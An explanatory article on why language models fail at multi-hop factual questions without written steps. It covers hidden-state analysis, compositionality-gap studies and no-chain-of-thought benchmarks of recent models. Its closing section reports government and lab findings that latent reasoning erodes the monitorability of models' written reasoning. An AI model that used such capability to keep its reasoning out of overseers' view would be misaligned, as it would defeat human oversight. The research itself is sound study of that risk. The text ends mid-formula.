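# Reading hidden states to find why language models fail at multi-hop questions

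## What does a multi-hop question demand of a transformer?

A multi-hop question takes two or more factual lookups to answer, and each lookup after the first needs the result of the one before. For example, completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A large language model may complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but still fail on the combined sentence when it must answer immediately. Reaching the answer without writing out any steps is called latent reasoning.

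The Imagine example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who write each fact as a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity. The question joins two triples:

(e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
(e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

Here e1 is the source entity, e2 is the bridge entity, and e3 is the answer entity. The bridge entity belongs to both triples, but its name does not appear in the prompt, which contains only the description "the performer of Imagine".

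Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat a relation as a function, so the answer is r2(r1(e1)). A function returns one value, but some relations have several correct objects. Lennon, for example, married twice. Yang and colleagues therefore use only facts with a single correct object or one that is far better known than the others, so "Cynthia", the name of Lennon's first wife, would count as a wrong answer. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, use a looser definition, under which any prompt that leaves its subject unnamed is multi-hop, such as "The first president of the United States fought in the".

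These demands don't apply when the prompt supplies the facts. A model that has just read "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" can copy the name from the text. In a latent two-hop question, the model must recall both facts from its weights, the numbers set during training.

### Tokens, positions and layers

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea breaks into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). Each token occupies one position in the prompt. Two positions matter most in what follows. The source position holds the last token of the source entity's name, and the last position holds the final token of the prompt, where the model produces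 its answer. In the Imagine prompt, the last position holds the word "is".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. The models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 of them. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there:

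h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

In this formula, h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a is the update from the layer's attention part, and m is the update from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network inside the layer. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

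Only attention moves information between positions. At the word "is", for example, attention in layer 12 can use the output of layer 11 at "Imagine". An MLP works on one position at a time. Researchers often describe MLPs as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the incoming vector makes the MLP add associated facts. After the top layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token. Some methods for reading hidden states apply the same matrix at earlier layers.

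Models of this type learn by predicting each next token. This would be trivial if a position could attend to later ones, so a mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. The hidden state at a word therefore depends only on that word and the words before it.

Word order therefore affects where the model can carry out each hop. In "The r2 of the r1 of e1 is", the form of the Imagine prompt, both relations come before the source entity. The model has already read "spouse" and "performer" when it reaches "Imagine", so it can identify Lennon at that position. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", which has the form "e1's r1's r2 is", both relations come after the source entity. The model can gather general information about the song at "Imagine", but it cannot single out the performer until it reaches "performer", or start on the spouse until it reaches "spouse".

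Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, illustrate the consequence with questions about Mozart's family. The hidden state at "Mozart's" is the same whether "mother" or "father" follows, so it has to support both questions. The state at "mother" is also the same whether the question stops there or continues to the mother's spouse. They report lower accuracy for this possessive form than for the form with "of", as in "the mother of Mozart". A layer-by-layer finding about one form may not hold for the other.

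### How a model recalls one fact

Most work on two hops starts from an account of one hop that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. They took about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and kept to prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". The account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs enrich the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name with many facts about the subject, wanted or not.
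2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the one attribute that fits from the enriched subject.

The evidence comes mostly from switching off parts of the model. To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the subject into its 50 most probable tokens and calculated what share were words associated with that subject on Wikipedia. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLP updates at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent when they cancelled the attention updates instead.

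They then blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect was greatest in earlier layers, which is why the account has the relation reaching the last position before the subject. As for extraction, in 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts at least one attention update at the last position had the eventual answer as its top word, against 31.3 per cent for MLP updates. Attention did more than copy the answer, which ranked on average only about 1,000th among all tokens in the subject's own hidden state.

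*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models the early attention layers contributed more. The paper's tests of those attention layers did not fully agree. Restoring the layers in a damaged run helped a great deal, but severing them did little harm. A third test, which blocked the layers' output, supported the first result. A DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but it is built on Qwen, so it adds little independent support. The claim that MLPs store the facts is therefore a fair first approximation for some model families but doubtful for others.

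Yu and colleagues found that recall in Llama 2 7B was spread over more of the model. Roughly layers 7 to 20 supplied general features of an entity, and layers 20 to 31 combined those features with a relation to produce the answer. This suggests that upper layers also hold factual knowledge.

### Replacing a hidden state to test what it does

Switching a component off removes everything it carries, which may be several things at once. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the value at one chosen place with the saved one. The researcher checks whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the patch for every place of interest.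 The place may be the whole hidden state at one layer and position, or something narrower, such as the output of a single MLP.

What the patch locates depends on how the two prompts differ. One names the Louvre and the other the Colosseum, so the patch locates the parts of the model that process the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation would instead locate the parts that detect which language the prompt is in.

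The direction of copying also affects what the result shows. If copying a value from a run that works into one that fails brings back the right answer, the value was sufficient to restore it. If copying from the failing run into the working one loses the answer, the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if an output needs components A and B together, restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still wrong, even though A is essential. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but that doesn't follow in a case like this.

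A patch on a two-hop question might copy the hidden state at "Imagine" into the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Heroes is", where the performer is David Bowie and the answer is Iman. If the answer switched to "Yoko Ono", the state must have contained enough to tell the two questions apart, but it might not yet have represented Lennon. A state that still represented only the song could have the same effect if enough layers remained to work out the performer.

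### Why a bridge entity can arrive too late

In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is part of the input, so the model can use every layer that is able to add facts about Lennon. In the two-hop prompt, the model must first work out that the person is Lennon, which it does only partway through its layers. It then has only the remaining layers to retrieve what it needs about him.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and only layers 5 to 15 can retrieve facts about Lennon. If the hidden state at the source position, "Imagine", represents Lennon by layer 9, attention can carry this information to the last position by layer 12, early enough to retrieve Yoko Ono. If it doesn't represent Lennon until layer 18, none of the 14 remaining layers can retrieve his spouse. Later positions don't help either, because layer 10 at the word "is" uses layer 9's output at "Imagine", which doesn't yet represent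 Lennon.

Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for failures in real models. Yu and colleagues' findings on upper layers show that real models have no such sharp cut-off, though *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training on single facts does not teach the upper layers the lookup that a second hop needs. The idea that models complete the hops in order is also a hypothesis. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three- and four-hop questions for which a reading method could recover the final answer from an earlier layer than it could recover the bridge entity.

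Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, say it can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the layers as a vertical stack over a row of tokens, in which a hidden state can pass information up the stack and to the right, but never down.

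A model can get around this problem by writing down the intermediate answer. Suppose the invented model finds Lennon at layer 18 and can write "John Lennon" before answering. The top layer turns the hidden state into the token "John", the model adds that token to the prompt and runs again, and it then produces "Lennon" in the same way. Both tokens now enter at the bottom layer and pass through layers 5 to 15, where the facts about Lennon are, so the model has only a one-hop question left to answer. Writing reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a word or two, but when the intermediate answer is a bridge entity, the next lookup needs only its name. Biran and colleagues remark that anyone who only wants correct answers would do far better to let the model write its steps.

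Theory supports the general point for long chains. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to do k successive lookups within its input, unless the layer's size grows with input length. He et al. trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, a task in which each step builds on the last. With written steps, the models solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 elements, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps.

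Such results concern tasks whose number of steps grows without limit, but a two-hop question always has two steps. A 32-layer model has plenty of layers for two lookups in a row. The invented model fails because it stores its facts about Lennon in layers before the one where Lennon appears.

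## Did the model lack a fact or fail to combine two facts it had?

A model that gets a multi-hop question wrong may lack one of the facts it needs. For example, it may never have learned who performed "Imagine", in which case rearranging its layers would not help. Researchers therefore also ask the model about each hop separately. If it answers both questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong, they count the case as a composition failure.

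Right answers need checking too, because the model may have taken a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. For example, many texts about "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two without using Lennon.

### The compositionality gap

The standard measure comes from Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose hops it answers correctly. For two hops:

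gap = (both hops right, combined question wrong) / (both hops right)

Both counts exclude questions with an unknown hop. Press and colleagues put the gap at about 40 per cent for the GPT-3 family. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) recount in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the test questions concerned celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses 6,547 prompts based on one of the datasets, Compositional Celebrities. Each prompt is about some attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, and the bridge entity is one of 117 countries.

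Press and colleagues also found that the gap did not shrink as models grew, but in later models it did. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72 per cent for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 39 per cent for the one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32 billion. The gains became smaller as the models grew, and Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion.

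These figures are not directly comparable with the 40 per cent for GPT-3. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the models ten examples of bare input and output pairs instead of full questions. Also, only two of the four tasks behind the averages involve looking up two facts. One asks for the capital of the country where a park lies, and the other for the birth year of a book's author. The remaining two tasks are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

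Comparing two models by their gaps is also difficult, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a small model knows both hops of 100 questions and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly. A larger model answers 80 of the same 100 correctly, but it also knows both hops of another 100 questions about more obscure entities, and answers 40 of those correctly. The larger model does better on the 100 questions they share, yet both models have a gap of 40 per cent. A gap that stays flat as models grow is therefore weak evidence that their ability to combine facts has not improved.

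### From 82,020 questions to a few hundred

A rate is enough to compare models, but anyone who wants to inspect hidden states needs individual cases of success and failure. Biran and colleagues built theirs outwards from the bridge entity. In April 2024 they took entities of several chosen types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and picked those with the most recorded statements. They then joined one fact leading to each entity with one leading away from it, and turned each pair into a sentence with handwritten templates. This gave 82,020 two-hop questions, which they filtered separately for each model:

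1. They deleted the source entity. If the model completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", it may simply be naming a popular person, so the question goes.
2. They deleted the first relation. If the model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", the song and the answer may be directly associated, so the question goes too.
3. They asked the full question and the first hop alone. If the model got both right, the question could enter the correct group.
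4. They asked both hops alone. If the model got both right but failed the full question, it could enter the incorrect group.
5. They sampled at random from each group, taking at most 100 correct and 50 incorrect cases for each type of bridge entity.

| Model | Left after steps 1 and 2 | Share removed by steps 1 and 2 | Incorrect group | Correct group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 73,058 | 11% | 202 | 173 |
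| Pythia 12B | 74,056 | 10% | 372 | 172 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 70,625 | 14% | 351 | 388 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70,972 | 13% | 413 | 554 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 71,569 | 13% | 371 | 379 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 70,334 | 14% | 595 | 656 |

The two deletions removed few questions. Far more were lost afterward, because many questions failed the tests of knowledge and the caps then cut what was left. Biran and colleagues chose the caps to make the correct and incorrect groups roughly equal, so the group sizes don't give a success rate. For example, LLaMA 3 8B's 379 correct and 371 incorrect cases don't mean that it answered about half of the questions correctly.

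The groups also have different requirements, and a case can enter the correct group without a test of whether the model can complete the second hop alone. If a model completes the Imagine question with "Yoko Ono" but cannot complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", the case still counts as correct, although a shortcut would be the obvious explanation. Such cases could account for part of any difference between the groups' hidden states.

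Deleting words detects only some shortcuts. A model might have memorised an association that needs the whole wording, so that neither "The spouse of the performer is" nor "The spouse of Imagine is" triggers it. The test also checks only the model's most probable completion. If "Yoko Ono" ranks second after the shortened prompt, the question still passes the test, even if restoring the deleted words raises the name's probability just enough to rank it first.

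The second deletion can also make the filter discard questions that the model answers by latent reasoning. Given "The spouse of Imagine is", a model might take the song to stand for its performer, identify Lennon and then retrieve his spouse. The filter would wrongly treat this as a shortcut.

### Correct, incorrect and missing

Liu and colleagues kept the cases of missing knowledge instead of discarding them. They worked with MQuAKE, a benchmark published in 2023 with questions of two to four hops, several wordings of each question and a record of every intermediate fact. They sorted the questions into three groups for each of two models:

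- **Correct**: the model answers the multi-hop question and every single hop.
- **Incorrect**: the model answers every single hop but fails the multi-hop question.
- **Missing**: the model fails the multi-hop question and at least one single hop.

Llama 3 8B had all the facts needed for 1,029 of the 1,330 two-hop questions and lacked at least one fact for the other 301. It answered 609 of the 1,029 correctly (59 per cent) and 420 incorrectly, a compositionality gap of 41 per cent. Its accuracy across all 1,330 questions was 46 per cent. Of the 840 four-hop questions, it answered 275 correctly and 397 incorrectly when it had all the facts, and it lacked at least one fact for the other 168. Its four-hop accuracy was therefore 41 per cent when it had every fact and 33 per cent overall.

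| Model | Hops | Correct | Incorrect | Missing | Success when all facts known | Success among cases listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 2 | 233 | 298 | 562 | 44% | 21% |
| GPT-J 6B | 3 | 133 | 366 | 605 | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 | 42 | 178 | 460 | 19% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 301 | 59% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 451 | 41% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 168 | 41% | 33% |

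GPT-J and Llama 3 8B failed mostly for different reasons. GPT-J failed 860 of the listed two-hop questions, and it lacked at least one fact in 65 per cent of those failures. Llama 3 8B failed 721, but it lacked a fact in only 42 per cent of them. Teaching GPT-J more facts would address most of its failures, but Llama 3 8B more often failed to combine facts it already had.

The last column differs from overall accuracy because the three groups leave out questions that the model answers correctly despite failing one of the hops. Liu and colleagues call these cases shortcuts, and including them would raise the success rates in that column. The correct group may also contain shortcuts, since a model that knows every hop can still answer the multi-hop question from a memorised association.

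Comparing the rows by number of hops is also risky. If Llama 3 8B succeeded at each join between two facts 59 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all three joins in a four-hop question about 21 per cent of the time. Its actual rate was 41 per cent. Shortcuts or easier questions could explain the difference. A question with four facts has more chances to include an unknown one, yet the missing group makes up 20 per cent of the four-hop cases and 23 per cent of the two-hop cases. This suggests the four-hop questions draw on better-known facts.

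### Excluding answers that training text may have given away

While the deletion tests look for shortcuts in the model's behaviour, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) looks for their likely origin in the training data. If the source entity and the answer entity appeared in the same stretch of training text, the model may have learned to associate them directly. The paper therefore leaves out every question for which this might have happened.

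One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The source entity is Johansson, the bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could give that answer without knowing the year, because training texts about Johansson may well mention the United States. It could also guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. The Imagine question would almost certainly fail the same test, because Ono's name appears in many texts about the song.

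For the resulting dataset, SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), Yang, Kassner and colleagues chose relations and facts for which the source and the answer were unlikely to appear together, and they excluded questions where the two might have done so in training. They also removed cases where a model might guess the answer or reach it through a partial match. In one example from Khandelwal and Pavlick's data, the wording of the question gives the answer away. The Toyota Alphard is made by Toyota, whose headquarters are in the city of Toyota, so a model could answer by copying a word from the car's name.

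Yang, Kassner and colleagues report latent composability, the share of combined questions that a model answers correctly without written steps when it knows the separate facts. This is one minus the compositionality gap, measured on questions with fewer shortcuts. Latent composability depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80 per cent when the bridge was a country but only 5 per cent when it was a year.

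Models can combine some facts latently even when the most obvious shortcuts are removed (the 80 per cent figure), but knowing both facts can be almost useless without written steps (the 5 per cent figure). Yang, Kassner and colleagues found signs of the bridge entity in hidden states more often for the kinds of question with higher composability, as one would expect if the models were reaching those answers through the bridge entity. They also found that latent multi-hop reasoning emerges during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text.

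Such large differences make any single average hard to interpret. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of questions with a country as the bridge and 5 per cent of those with a year. It would score about 43 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. The same model would score 72.5 per cent if nine questions in ten had a country as the bridge. Biran and colleagues' caps for each type of bridge entity limit this problem within their samples, but MQuAKE and Compositional Celebrities have different mixes of bridge types.

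No search of training text can rule out shortcuts completely. For example, a sentence that calls Johansson an American actress connects her to the answer without containing the words "United States". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) concludes that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of what models achieve without written steps. It also warns that filtering documents at the scale of a pretraining corpus is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about memorisation. Training a model on invented facts avoids the problem, since no earlier document can have mentioned them.

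Excluding every suspicious pair can also remove questions that the model answers by way of the bridge entity, since it may do so even when the two names appear together in thousands of documents. SOCRATES leaves out all such pairs, so its results describe relatively unfamiliar pairings. They are better evidence of whether a model can reason latently than of how often it does so on the questions people usually ask.

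### How much one right answer shows

All these methods count a fact as known if the model gives the right answer when asked, usually once, which may overstate what the model knows. Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly under 80 per cent of wordings and always correctly combines the facts it recalls. If its success under one wording is independent of its success under the others, it will recall both facts inside the combined question only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. Its measured gap would then be 36 per cent, close to the figure for GPT-3, even though it never failed to combine two facts it had recalled.

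A model knows some real facts under almost any wording and others under hardly any. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote four variants of each of 79 facts about historical events, such as the year of the telephone's invention. They counted a question as a fair test only if the model answered each sub-question correctly and gave consistent answers across the variants of every fact in the question. Between 15 and 44 per cent of the cases that passed the usual check on sub-questions failed the stricter check on wording.

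Removing those cases lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, so unstable knowledge accounted for some of the gap but not most of it. These figures don't transfer directly to questions like the one about Imagine, because the combined questions asked models to compare or order events by date, and the prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. Unstable recall could matter more or less when models answer without writing out their reasoning.

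Problems with scoring or answer format can also look like composition failures. Yu, Xing and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent failures and judged that 70 of them (28 per cent) had substantially correct reasoning and were counted as failures because of the scoring or the answer format.

A strict test may also miss knowledge that a model has. The version of Llama 3 8B without post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions) scored 0 per cent for stable recall of the historical facts, which Yu, Xing and colleagues interpret as missing knowledge. Yet a Llama 3 8B model answered both hops of 1,029 two-hop questions in the MQuAKE test. The score of zero on well-known dates probably reflects how such a model handles a long list of instructions more than what it knows.

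The wording of the combined question also affects whether a chain counts as a composition failure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models answered nearly every hop correctly but only about half of the combined questions. Gemma 3 1B answered all 40 single hops correctly and got 11 combined questions right in each of two wordings, but only nine chains were right in both. Four of the 20 chains were therefore composition failures in one wording and successes in the other, two in each direction.

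The models' typical error in that test was to give the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that the model completed the first hop but not the second. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish this error from a random wrong guess.

### What strict filters leave behind

Each added check leaves cleaner cases but fewer of them. Yu, Xing and colleagues began with 30 questions that involve two facts. For DeepHermes 3, a model trained on examples of written reasoning, 19 remained after the check on stable recall. It failed nine of them (47 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 70 per cent.

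Biran and colleagues' groups are large enough to avoid the worst of this. For a rate near 40 per cent among the 371 incorrect cases of LLaMA 3 8B, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. However, that margin covers only chance variation in sampling from the questions that passed the filters, and doesn't account for questions that the procedure made unlikely or impossible to include.

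The bridge entities are among the best documented in Wikidata, and the caps give rare entity types more weight than they would have in an ordinary set of questions. Each model also has its own incorrect group, made up of facts that model knows. If a repair works on 57 per cent of one model's failures and 39 per cent of another's, part of the difference may come from the questions rather than the models.

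## How often do current models succeed without written steps?

Biran and colleagues examined the hidden states of models from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest models now fail less often. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an evaluation of newer commercial models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, correctly answering 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions without writing any steps. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

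### Questions built around numbers

Greenblatt's questions combine real facts that have little to do with each other. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would lead a model to associate Tesla with radon.

Greenblatt began with questions whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number then identifies an element, the nth state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + n. Some questions go on from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to the year or day of the month they were born. If the result is another number, it can start another lookup, so the chain can reach four hops. No question uses the same type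 of lookup twice.

Testing models only on invented facts would rule out memorised answers, but it could understate how well they combine facts learned in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Greenblatt limited lucky guesses by choosing lookups with many possible intermediate values and final answers, so that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time for either. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "the 17th US president". This phrase appears so often beside "Andrew Johnson" that a model could treat it as his name, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop one.

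These precautions make shortcuts unlikely, but they are less strict than the training-data checks that Yang, Kassner and colleagues used. The questions also follow fairly few patterns, and most of the bridge entities are numbers. Years were the hardest bridge entities for the models that Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested, so the same model might do better on questions like the one about "Imagine", where the bridge is a person.

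Missing knowledge explains few of the failures, at least for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7 per cent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could reason in writing first, so almost all of its wrong immediate answers were composition failures. An older model such as GPT-4 may have lacked more of the facts.

### Making a model answer at once

Greenblatt counted a response as correct only if it contained just the answer, so "Tesla died at 86, so radon" would be wrong. The scoring allowed a few stock openings such as "the answer is", but the models almost never used them.

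Gemini 3 Pro was harder to test because Google offers no way to switch its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply for it, showed it 20 solved examples to discourage reasoning, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back with it. Gemini might still have reasoned without the service returning the text, but Greenblatt put the chance that this had greatly inflated its scores at a bit less than 10 per cent. Large inflation is unlikely because responses could be at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for hidden steps. Gemini also did no better than the other models on four-hop questions, which should have been easy for it with hidden written reasoning. The unusual set-up could also have lowered its scores.

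### The scores

Greenblatt also tried adding filler, which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

| Model | Filler | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | none | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | none | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions and 3.9 per cent of the three-hop questions. Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4's three-hop scores are so close to the guessing rate, however, that they are weak evidence that it can answer such questions without guessing.

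Gemini's lead over Opus 4 depends on which facts the questions use. On two-hop questions limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's success rate rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini's fell from 60 to 53. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini knows award winners unusually well, and this set had no questions about them.

Gemini's three-hop score is about what we would expect if each of the two joins between facts succeeded 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other (0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent). At that rate, it should answer about 22 per cent of four-hop questions, which have three joins, but it scored near chance. The extra join alone doesn't seem to explain this drop. Running out of layers would have this effect, but the longer questions may also rely on facts that the model recalls less easily.

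The network's depth doesn't directly explain why filler helps. The filler numbers are the same for every question, so they contain no information about Tesla or radon. They add positions where the model can compute in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of steps it can carry out. So if Gemini reaches an answer by two real lookups only when it has filler, its network was already deep enough for both.

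Repeating the question several times worked about as well as filler. Repetition may help because a mask hides later words from the model as it processes each word. When the model first reaches "Tesla", it may not have processed the part that says what is being asked about him, but by the second copy it has processed the whole question.

### Two facts side by side and two in a row

Some questions need several facts, none of which depends on another. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. His test question for 2026 was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

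Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without it, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt found the same pattern in larger sets of similar questions. When the answer was the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7 per cent and Gemini 89.0 per cent. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 per cent. The second set left out atomic numbers as inputs, so the facts were not quite the same. A model can look up the two numbers in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. One would expect this drop if lookups in sequence are the main difficulty.

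Models were also less accurate on longer sums, though they still did better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same length. Greenblatt had expected a larger difference. With six facts to add, 75 per cent of Gemini's answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically about 288. Scoring only exact answers hides such near misses. When the answer is an element's name, a wrong answer shows much less about how far the model got.

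Opus 4.5 did far better when it didn't need to recall facts. Greenblatt gave it a table for each hop, such as a list of physics Nobel laureates by year, and repeated the question and the tables. It then answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. Its layers can therefore carry out at least three lookups in a row when each one only requires matching text in the prompt. Recall may be harder because it takes more layers than matching text, or because the fact is stored in layers that the computation has already passed.

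Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, listed who else was born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent, and no model reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of their gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Different wordings and answer formats didn't help, nor did several designs that combined attention with other mechanisms.

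An 8-billion-parameter model that can't reliably follow a link within its prompt may fail a two-hop question for reasons that no longer apply to a frontier model such as Opus 4.5, so studying small models as stand-ins for large ones may be misleading. The Llama 3 model of the same size does better on two-hop questions, so parameter count alone doesn't determine what a model can do.

### Models released later in 2026

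Later models have improved further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written steps. On one set of questions, Sol did badly on all, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The questions were chosen to illustrate this difference, so the results don't give a success rate to compare with Gemini's 60 per cent.

Redwood Research's 2026 paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more kinds of problem and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.) GPT-5.5, the leading model in the study, succeeded half the time without written steps on tasks that take people about three minutes. This time horizon had been doubling about every 373 days (plausible range 167 to 691).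 At the 373-day rate, it would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Astra appears to be ahead of that trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached only about 6 minutes. At Redwood Research's central rate, an increase of that size would take nearly three years. The two studies used different tasks, so their times are not directly comparable, and a long mathematics problem may need many steps of calculation but little recall of obscure facts.

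AISI is interested in oversight. If a model can solve a problem without writing its reasoning, people who read that reasoning learn less about what the model is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists models' need to write out their reasoning as one of several properties that have made them easier to monitor and are now weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

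Pretraining seems to be responsible for much of the improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to reason without written steps to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

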